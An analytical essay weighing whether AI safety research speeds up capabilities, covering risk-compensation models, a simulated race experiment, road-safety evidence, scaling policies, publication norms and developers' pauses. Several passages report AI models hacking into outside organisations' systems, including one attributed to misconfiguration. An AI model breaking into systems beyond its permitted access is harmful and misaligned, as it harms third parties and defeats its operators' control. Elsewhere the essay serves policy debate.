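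RLHF fits Krueger's description fairly well, since it made chatbots much more useful but did not let anyone see how they reach their answers. Krueger also dislikes the term "alignment tax", partly because it suggests that a developer who accepts the tax gets an aligned system. A model can score better after safety training while it remains just as hard to find out whether it is safe or to keep a person involved in its decisions.

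But a safer method can make things worse in this way only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back. If the company in the example had been willing to deploy at a risk of 20%, the first method would have been good for everyone.

### A careful developer has more room to compensate

The essay *Notes on risk compensation* works out what happens with a single AI company and no rivals. Let $S$ be the amount of safety work that other people have done and $C$ the level of capability the company chooses. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is $e^{-C/S}$. The company values a good outcome at $C + k$, where $k$ is how much better it thinks life without AI is than a catastrophe. It therefore chooses $C$ to maximise

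$$e^{-C/S}(C+k)$$

which gives $C = S - k$ whenever $S$ is greater than $k$.

When $k = 1$ and there are two units of safety work, the company chooses a capability of 1 and the risk of catastrophe is 39%. With four units, it chooses a capability of 3 and the risk is 53%. Doubling the safety work makes a catastrophe more likely, even though the company understands the risk perfectly and doesn't want one. With one unit or less, it would build nothing dangerous. The essay compares this to flying. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

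The result depends on the company always having something more capable to build. Suppose instead that it can't usefully go beyond a capability of 3. Eight units of safety work then reduce the risk to 31%, because the company can't trade the extra safety for more capability. Aeroplanes seem to have become safer for a similar reason, since flying recklessly would gain passengers little more than a few minutes.

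So the size of the effect depends on how much fear of accidents holds developers back. A commenter on the essay saw little such restraint in AI and thought that, without it, safety work just makes AI safer. The essay's author mostly agreed about the present but expected more restraint once AI offered enormous benefits along with large risks. Anthropic's delay of its Mythos model suggests that some restraint now exists. If better safeguards end such a delay, they lead to a deployment that wouldn't otherwise have happened so soon. A careful company therefore has more room for risk compensation than a reckless one.

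The essay also suggests preferring methods that help most with systems companies were going to deploy anyway. A method that mainly makes the most powerful systems safer is more likely to lead a company to build such a system.

### What happens when developers race?

Competition gives developers another reason to respond to extra safety by moving faster. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states competing to deploy a risky technology that both learn more about over time. At any time, each state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. Each state would rather lose the race than suffer the disaster.

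Stafford and colleagues find that when the competitors aren't using the riskiest technology, risk compensation can reduce or reverse the benefit of making it safer. For instance, suppose the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and the powerful one has a 30% chance, so both states choose the weaker one. If research cuts the 30% to 15%, one of them may decide that the powerful version is worth the risk, and the other may feel forced to follow. Cutting it to 4% would have made them both safer than they were at the start. Bitter enemies who were already using the powerful version have nothing riskier to switch to, so any improvement helps them. (These percentages are invented.)

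The more recent *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate the size of the effect for AI companies. In its model, three companies race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that beats human scientists in every field. Each company uses 5% of its computing power for safety research and chooses a fixed share for capability research. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three would have gained. Gan assumes that the danger ends when the race does. Using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, he starts with a race that lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, and fits the model so that each company puts half of its computing power into capability research.

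Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies didn't change their behaviour, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the higher productivity levels he tried, this shift toward capability research cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

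In Gan's model, more productive safety research makes each month of delay more useful but leaves less danger for a delay to remove. The second effect is larger, so the companies race faster. They also race faster when Gan makes safety research less productive, because waiting then achieves too little. So even within this model, safer methods don't always lead to faster development. The exact percentages depend on a scenario whose inputs are mostly judgements, and the companies in it care about neither current sales nor their reputations. Still, most of the safety gain remains even though the model includes strong competition and a serious shared danger.

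### 338 people in a simulated AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports on how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 338 participants online and paired them, with each person playing a technology company. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

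Choosing Unsafe made it more likely that a player who won or tied would then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group.

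The researchers predicted before the experiment that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, didn't predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added afterwards, chose Unsafe more often, but the difference was not significant in the main analysis of later rounds.

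Players did not take more risks when the maximum was lowered from 90% to 60%, a change much like giving developers a safer method. This result does not fit the theory of risk compensation well. Players may have found the rule for setbacks hard to follow, or a smaller effect may have gone undetected, but the experiment does not support the idea that people keep their total risk constant.

The finding in the title came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous choice. If two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. Being behind was a less consistent predictor. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each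 step behind, but this result was barely significant and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds were slightly lower for each step behind.

This game is weak evidence that an AI company would copy a rival that cuts corners, though one might well do so. Every group faced the same competition, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without a rival. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. The players also had no regulators, customers or colleagues to answer to. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that legal liability and the commercial value of reliable systems can change how competitors behave.

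### Evidence from roads

Researchers have studied risk compensation for much longer in road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined American rules from the 1960s that required several safety features in cars. The features included seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced total deaths. He concluded that an increase in deaths among people outside the cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them.

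Later researchers mostly disagreed with Peltzman. Robertson's *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) cited several studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced occupant deaths. Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) found that drivers offset some of the benefit, but that the engineering gains were much larger. Garbacz's *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with better data and found little or no offset.

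The answer varies a lot from one safety measure to another. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, compares the safety gain that engineers expect with the gain that people actually get:

$$\Delta S_{\text{actual}} = (1+f)\,\Delta S_{\text{expected}}$$

The value of $f$ is 0 if nobody changes their behaviour, −1 if people cancel the whole gain, and below −1 if they end up less safe than before. In the earlier example, a company that halves the risk of each deployment and makes 50% more of them gets half of the expected gain, so $f$ is −0.5.

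| Change | What happened | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt laws | Drivers made to wear belts drove no less carefully | Close to none |
| Faster acceleration | Drivers gained 0.50 seconds of safety when crossing traffic, but accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter | About three quarters |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | Drivers took less care on snow and ice; they had as many crashes, but less severe ones | Partial |
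| Painted pedestrian crossings | Cars hit about twice as many people, relative to the number crossing | More than full |

The crossings are the most worrying case in the table, but they may not be the kind of risk compensation described so far. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe although drivers were no more careful, which is closer to misplaced trust in a safety label. When a measure really worked, people usually kept at least part of the benefit. Research on COVID-19 fits this pattern. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood nearer to someone in a mask, but that this offset at most part of the mask's protection.

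### Would AI developers behave like drivers?

In a 2000 review of the evidence on risk compensation, James Hedlund argued that people are likely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk if they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to behave differently and they are free to do so. Most drivers don't know about the beams inside their car doors, for instance, so they are unlikely to drive faster because of them.

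AI developers clearly meet the first condition, since they build and test the safety methods themselves. They also have a reason to change their behaviour, because deploying more brings in revenue and keeps them ahead of rivals. They are largely free to change it. Six large AI and chip companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that provides for safety audits, but Gan points out that it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI.

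Developers only partly meet the condition that the safety measure affects them. A company benefits fully from a method that prevents embarrassing answers, lawsuits or lost customers, but much less from one that prevents a catastrophe, because most of the victims would be other people. If the company wasn't being very cautious to protect those people, it has little caution to give up when a method makes them safer.

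Extra deployment in response to a safer method matters most when it increases a risk that the method doesn't reduce. Suppose a method halves the chance that a chatbot causes a scandal but doesn't change the chance that it helps someone build a weapon. If the company then doubles its deployments, it can expect as many scandals as before and twice the risk of helping with a weapon. Peltzman claimed to have found a similar effect on the roads, where seat belts and padding protected people inside the car but not pedestrians.

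Nobody has measured risk compensation among AI developers, and it would be hard to measure because a company may take years to turn a safer method into a larger deployment. Judging by the road studies and Gan's model, when a method reduces the danger of catastrophe, extra risk-taking is more likely to offset part of the safety gain than all of it. It could offset all of it if fear of catastrophe is the main thing restraining a developer. When a method mainly protects the company from embarrassment and the extra deployments put everyone else at risk, the added risk is likely to offset the whole gain and could easily exceed it.

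## Can safety researchers set norms of restraint?

If developers copy safety researchers who press ahead, they might also copy those who hold back. Amodei has run Anthropic partly in the hope that they will. He argues that a developer with competitive AI can push its rivals to be more careful by showing that caution is practical, and he calls this a race to the top. Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's safety practices, but mostly the less burdensome ones.

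### How would a race to the top work?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects influence to spread in several ways. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals have to match those practices to compete for staff. Published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry.

His main evidence is about hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, and many of them joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those people to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

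The hiring effect should work well for a practice that costs less than the staff it attracts are worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing detailed risk reports costs a company $5 million a year and wins it four researchers, each worth $2 million a year. The company comes out $3 million ahead, so a rival would have reason to copy it even without caring about safety. Holding back a finished model for four months might cost hundreds of millions, and a company would need a great many recruits to cover that. Recruits may also exaggerate their support for a practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the hiring effect but worries that candidates will praise whatever practice helps them fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what recruits want.

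Capability-relevant safety methods fit Amodei's account well. A developer with weak models has few jobs to offer and few customers to lose, so its caution puts no pressure on other developers. If its safety training also improves its product, rivals can't dismiss the training as unnecessary.

Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, so it matters how much of a lead the strategy needs. In October 2026 he wrote that the race to the top is hugely more effective when the company practising it is at the frontier, meaning among the developers of the most capable models. He added in a footnote to his November essay that a company needn't be in first place, though the effect is then not quite as powerful. If that is right, Anthropic could give up first place and keep most of its influence, as Mowshowitz also points out. He thinks that Anthropic's idea of "the top" is far too low,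 and that reaching it doesn't justify racing to superintelligence.

### Who copied the scaling policies?

A scaling policy lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test its models for, and the safeguards it will need before training or releasing a model with those abilities. The idea came from ARC Evals, the nonprofit team that later became METR. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and other developers followed.

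| Developer | First published framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon | February 2025 | 17 |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks early enough that Anthropic's example is a plausible reason. They competed with Anthropic for the same researchers and employed people who worried about the same dangers. The companies in the last row were probably keeping a promise to governments instead. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the Paris summit.

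Anthropic's example may still have helped indirectly, since governments could ask for these frameworks more easily once three companies had written or were writing one. California went further with SB 53, which has required large AI developers to publish a framework since January 2026. The spread of these frameworks is probably the best evidence for the race to the top. A voluntary practice spread to two close rivals, then became a promise to governments, and then law in the state where most of the leading developers are based. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its scaling policy separate.

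Meanwhile, Anthropic was changing its own policy, which in 2023 had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) reports that the company then released Claude 4 Opus under third-level protections without having fully defined the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later added that its current policy did say which abilities would require the fourth level, but Obsolete found that the detailed warning signs Anthropic had originally promised were missing.

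In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a more important promise, to stop developing more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, whatever its rivals did. The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without outside help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

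These may be good reasons, but the first raises doubts about the idea of a race to the top. Anthropic's promise to stop was supposed to encourage other developers to make similar promises. Two and a half years later, Anthropic dropped the promise, and one reason it gave was how other developers were likely to behave.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already defended revisable commitments. He argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades, and compares early commitments to the first version of a product, which a company releases and then improves as it finds faults. He suggests that critics focus less on how rigorous the early versions are and more on how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions. That makes sense for a test of biological knowledge that turns out to measure the wrong thing,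 but it is less convincing for a promise to stop, because much of such a promise's value is that the company can't drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

A company can avoid the cost of going first by promising to slow down only if everyone else does. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says that Anthropic had made a pledge like this by June 2026, and that it would never have to keep it because some rival would always refuse. In Granovetter's threshold model, this is a group in which nobody will act until all the others have, so

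$$F(0) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad F(1) = 1$$

No developer slows down first, but if they all slowed down together, none would have a reason to speed up again. Getting them all to slow down would take an agreement or a law, since no single company's example can do it.

### What did Calvin and Amodei disagree about?

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, challenged Anthropic's record on 19 October 2026. He wrote that the company's answer to complaints about its leaked AI safety bill still didn't address the central issue. His objections included its abandoned promise to pause, $500 billion of deals for computing power and Claude's growing role in AI development. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents where Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration,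 a claim it later retreated from.

Amodei replied on 21 October with nine decisions that he said had been commercially costly but had made AI safer. Anthropic first had models of its Mythos class in February, for example, but released them generally only in June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei thought that this had probably cost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. He also listed:

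- strict filters on biological questions
- a refusal to sell to companies controlled from China
- support for SB 53, which he said Anthropic had wanted to be stronger
- a call in June for the government to have the power to block model releases

He conceded that Anthropic could have better handled the letter, the leaked bill and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". He said that the chip deals and the use of Claude in AI development were ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and that the scaling policy had needed more flexibility.

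A race to the top requires rivals to copy such choices, and Amodei's own list suggests that they often don't. As far as he knows, Anthropic is still the only frontier company that refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. He says that its biological filters block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. He also says that competitors sometimes win customers from Anthropic by advertising how permissive their own models are, in which case competition rewards the less cautious company.

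Some of the choices may have been worth making anyway. Amodei says the Mythos delay gave many companies time to secure their systems before powerful hacking tools became widely available, a benefit that didn't depend on rivals doing the same. But it didn't last very long, since by October Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

### Does trying to lead change the leader?

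Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, quit in the summer of 2026, partly because of doubts about whether the company was making the world better. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's good intentions make it easier for the company to lower its standards.

If employees believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic to them, even when that means compromising on safety. In Zarkesh's account, the company was at first unsure whether it should do capability research at all. It then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. Zarkesh cites the abandoned promise to pause as one of the safety policies that gave way to competitive pressure.

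Zarkesh also thinks this reasoning gives Anthropic an incentive to distrust other developers, because much of its case for leading is that the others would lead worse. If OpenAI turns out to be reasonably careful, that case gets weaker, and people who have built their identity around doing good have to consider that their work may have been harmful. Zarkesh says this bias was hard to recognise among intelligent colleagues who shared it.

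In the letter, Zarkesh gives Anthropic considerable credit for its safety research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices, but still finds its overall effect hard to justify. Zarkesh argues that the company sped up the race and that its hostile view of competitors and China hindered cooperation. This is one former employee's judgement, and Zarkesh doesn't estimate what would have happened without Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) summarises Zarkesh as saying that a good example has little effect on rivals without trust and cooperation. The limited other evidence fits this claim. In the donation experiments, people who didn't feel close to those they watched copied their bad behaviour and ignored the good.

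Zarkesh expects the same bias to affect negotiations over how fast to develop AI. Every proposal will face reasonable objections, and Anthropic may find it hard to tell whether it objects on the merits or because the proposal would make it lose the lead. OpenAI has the same problem, since it may favour rules that suit its own models.

### Did anyone slow down because of Anthropic?

In his September 2026 call to slow down, or "pace the frontier", Amodei wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

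Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for the plan, and that Altman said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold China back.

OpenAI's promise about evaluators is the clearest case of a rival copying Anthropic that autumn. Altman made it right after Amodei's essay, and it matched an unusual and specific proposal. The promise was also fairly easy to make, and Mowshowitz reports that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because evaluators with an employee's access would see valuable trade secrets.

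OpenAI's decision to slow down is much harder to credit to Anthropic. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (2026) reported on 20 August, more than three weeks before Amodei's essay, that OpenAI was slowing its development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report from 11 September, says Altman had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other developers. In a statement quoted by The Indian Express, Altman said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks.

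Both companies had recently been alarmed by similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several, beginning with OpenAI's disclosure in July that its AI had hacked the start-up Hugging Face. Within two months, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems. These incidents would have given every developer a reason for caution whatever Anthropic did. KTVU also reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. This is better evidence that safety researchers can restrain their own employer than that one company can restrain another.

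On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

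Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures in the table are medians, and the group considers them highly uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up as AI development accelerates | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
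| 60–90-day wait, for every improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

In the model, postponing the run by six weeks causes only two or three days of delay because the rest of the company's research continues. By January its researchers will presumably have better methods, so the postponed run should produce a stronger AI than the original would have. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. It also counts only delay, while Anthropic mainly wanted the time for security and alignment work, which could be worth more. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new AI model.

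Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. The announcement doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic financially. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares rose 15.9% that day, though Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close. If investors do reward a delay, rivals have a reason to copy it, but they may copy only delays too short to matter.

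OpenAI made its own proposal at about the same time. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ words or word fragments $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it is

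$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each one, having seen those before it. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. Perplexity is fairly easy to compare, but Zarkesh points out that it says little about the effects of later training and safeguards, so two models with the same perplexity could differ a lot in how dangerous they are. OpenAI also leaves open where the first limit would be and who would enforce it.

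OpenAI published its own perplexity figures over time, although developers normally guard them closely. Zarkesh called this a true olive branch because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate.

OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that shared standards would stop cautious developers from falling behind. This implies that cautious developers still lose ground to competitors. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants legislation and says nobody should rely entirely on large technology companies to regulate themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to giving Amodei much say in the rules, because his company is winning the race the rules would govern.

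### Should researchers withhold capability-relevant methods?

A safety researcher who doesn't run a company can still decide what to publish. In *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities until someone understands what they are doing. He addressed people who do this for its own sake and exempted those for whom it is a regrettable side effect of alignment research, so his request doesn't cover most capability-relevant safety methods. But he has separately encouraged interpretability researchers, who study how AI models work internally, to keep their work private if it could significantly advance capabilities.

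Some people go much further and think alignment researchers should share almost all their ideas about AI only in private, with colleagues they trust. Far more people are trying to build superintelligence than to align it, and they have far more money, so they will get more use out of most published ideas. On this view, researchers should avoid drawing attention even to ideas that are already public, because doing so helps them spread. They also shouldn't excuse a paper because its effect is small, since it still pushes in the wrong direction, a point that resembles Glover's argument about the bandits and the beans.

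This advice is hard to follow because nobody has built a good system for sharing such research privately. One proponent admits this and tells researchers to keep their ideas to themselves for now. Doing so would keep the work from other safety researchers as well as from capability researchers.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan took a more moderate position in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They concluded that the answer depends on how much a particular result helps alignment compared with capabilities. They recommended publishing most low-risk work widely, but sharing work that could do more to advance capabilities with a few trusted people and organisations first.

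Whether restricted sharing is better depends on how much of the benefit those trusted people can provide. Suppose that publishing a result brings safety research forward by 14 days and capabilities by one day, and that a day of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a day of safety progress does good. Publishing is then worth

$$14 - 10 \times 1 = 4$$

days of safety research. If a trusted group could get 80% of the safety benefit with only 10% of the capability gain, restricted sharing would be worth $11.2 - 1 = 10.2$ days. But if the group could get only 20% of the benefit, restricted sharing would be worth $2.8 - 1 = 1.8$ days, and the researchers should publish.

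Secrecy probably slows safety research more than capability research. A large AI company has hundreds of researchers who can share results internally. Safety researchers are fewer and more scattered across universities, nonprofits and companies, so they depend more on published papers. Newcomers also need published work to learn from, because nobody has a reason yet to trust them with private results.

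People who favour publishing add that few safety papers have clearly improved capabilities. RLHF is the main exception, and interpretability has produced a smaller one. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect when a piece of text has appeared before and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Later that year Fu, Dao and colleagues, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used a small test based on this ability to find out what a rival type of model couldn't do, and designed a new one that could. The paper on Mamba, a better-known successor, used a similar test. Safety research did contribute to a capability gain here, but the test was one useful idea among many, and its effect was much smaller than RLHF's effect on chatbots. There may be other cases that nobody outside the companies knows about, since engineers rarely announce which papers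 helped them.

Closed research is also harder to check. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research private by default. Two years later it reported that the main line of work had made too little progress and that it was looking for other approaches. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the ideas had been bad or had only needed more people. When a safety team inside a company doesn't publish a method, the company normally still gets it and can use it to improve its products, but outside researchers can't test it and auditors can't use it.

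Like the refusal of Glover's weapons scientist, withholding a method sets an example only if people know about it. But a researcher who announces that she is withholding a method reveals that it exists and roughly what it can do. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it described its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. The decision got researchers talking about publication norms, but two computer science graduates still released a model of the same size that August, and OpenAI released the full version in November.

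### Why were mirror bacteria easier?

Biologists have had more success with a norm of restraint. The proteins in living things are built almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be a synthetic organism with both reversed. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article in *Science*, 38 scientists, including Kate Adamala, warned that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that few natural enemies could keep them in check. They recommended that nobody try to create mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

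Adamala and some of her co-authors had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that goal. This gave them the kind of standing Amodei hopes to earn, because they understood the technology and had something to lose. They also refused to continue and publicly explained why, as Glover's weapons scientist might have done. Leaders in a race to the top, by contrast, are expected to keep building while they argue for caution, so their example can encourage others to do both.

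But the circumstances were far more favourable than in AI. The scientists thought that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company was selling them and no investor was waiting for a return. Only a few laboratories had the skills to work towards making them. Researchers could also keep most of the benefits, because the proposed ban doesn't cover individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting drugs. A country that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own people too, so there was little military advantage in developing them first.

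The norm has not been seriously tested, since nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium when the scientists asked everyone to stop. It could weaken if the work became cheap or profitable. Still, they acted while restraint required giving up little, and they drew an easily recognised line at whether a mirror organism can reproduce.

A possible equivalent of mirror bacteria in AI is what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding. He thinks no company should do this, and says AI isn't yet capable of it. But companies already use AI to write code, filter training data and speed up their chips, and they make money at every step. Biologists can give up mirror bacteria and still work with mirror molecules, but an AI company would have to decide which of the tools it uses every day to give up.

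## Do the indirect effects outweigh the direct one?

Christiano's estimate multiplies A (safety researchers' share of the field), B (how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with trying to) and C (the harm of a month of faster capabilities, relative to the good of a month of safety progress). It leaves out how other people react. To include that, let $m$ be the share of other AI researchers who change their behaviour because of the safety researchers' example, and $s$ the fraction by which each of them speeds up capabilities. Together they bring capabilities forward by an extra $m \times s$ months per month, so a month of safety progress has a net value of

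$$1 - C(AB + ms)$$

With A at 1%, B at 10% and C at 10, the direct harm is 1% of the benefit. The norm effect does as much harm as the direct effect when $ms$ is 0.1%, for example if 1% of the field speeds up by 10%. It cancels the rest of the benefit only when $ms$ reaches 9.9%, for example if 33% of the field speeds up by 30%. The norm effect could therefore be fifty times as large as the direct harm and the work would still do more good than harm. Critics can't show that the work is harmful overall just by showing that its indirect effects are larger than the direct one.

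### How many capabilities researchers is one safety researcher worth?

If A is 1%, about one in a hundred researchers in the field works on safety. A norm effect of 9.9% is then like adding about ten full-time capabilities researchers for each safety researcher.

People have argued about this number. Around 2022, on a forum for effective altruists, a poster called Agrippa asked why the movement was so polite to people doing ordinary capabilities work when many of its members thought such work was terrible. According to Agrippa, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thought it was worth tolerating five capabilities researchers for each safety researcher gained. Ngo himself argued that capabilities work might be very harmful directly but was also one of the best ways to build skills. Agrippa doubted that most people who planned to switch to safety later would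 do so.

Five is within the limit of ten. But if A is 10%, Christiano's higher guess, the limit falls to 0.9, well below five. Someone at MATS, which trains safety researchers, put the limit nearer a hundred but didn't think ten was crazy. The formula gives about a hundred if A is 1% and C is only 1.

The ratio between the two groups can be misleading on its own. One defender of training programmes imagined a field with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme that adds 500 to each. The ratio improves from 10:1 to 7:1, but with B at 10% and C at 10, the benefit from the new safety researchers exactly offsets the harm from all the newcomers. If C were any higher, the programme would do net harm despite the better ratio.

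### What would change the result?

The limit on the norm effect is sensitive to C and to how much safety progress the work really produces.

| Assumptions | Direct cost as a share of the benefit | Norm effect that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 1% | 9.9% |
| C is 50 | 5% | 1.9% |
| C is 100 | 10% | 0.9% |
| C is 10, but the safety benefit is a tenth as large | 10% | 0.9% |
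| C is 50 and the safety benefit is a tenth as large | 50% | 0.1% |

In the last case, it would be enough for 1% of the field to speed up by 10%.

By Habryka's figures, RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks, before allowing for the chance that others would have developed RLHF anyway. If each week of speed-up must be offset by C weeks of safety progress, the research was worthwhile only if it advanced safety by at least 40 to 80 weeks when C is 10, or 8 to 16 weeks when C is 2. Christiano thought C had been much lower than 10 in those years, so he and Habryka could agree on the speed-up and still disagree about whether the work was worthwhile.

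The formula also averages over all safety research, but a team's technical contribution depends on its size and skill, and its effect on norms depends on its fame. With the starting values, a team of ten can add the equivalent of about a hundred capabilities researchers before it does more harm than good. In a field of 60,000, a famous team might lead 600 people to speed up by 10%, which adds the equivalent of 60 researchers. If they sped up by 20%, that would add 120, and the team's work would do more harm than good.

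These figures assume that the norm effect lasts only as long as the work. If a project takes one year and changes other people's habits for five, its norm effect is five times as large. Any extra safety research it inspires over those years should be weighed against that effect.

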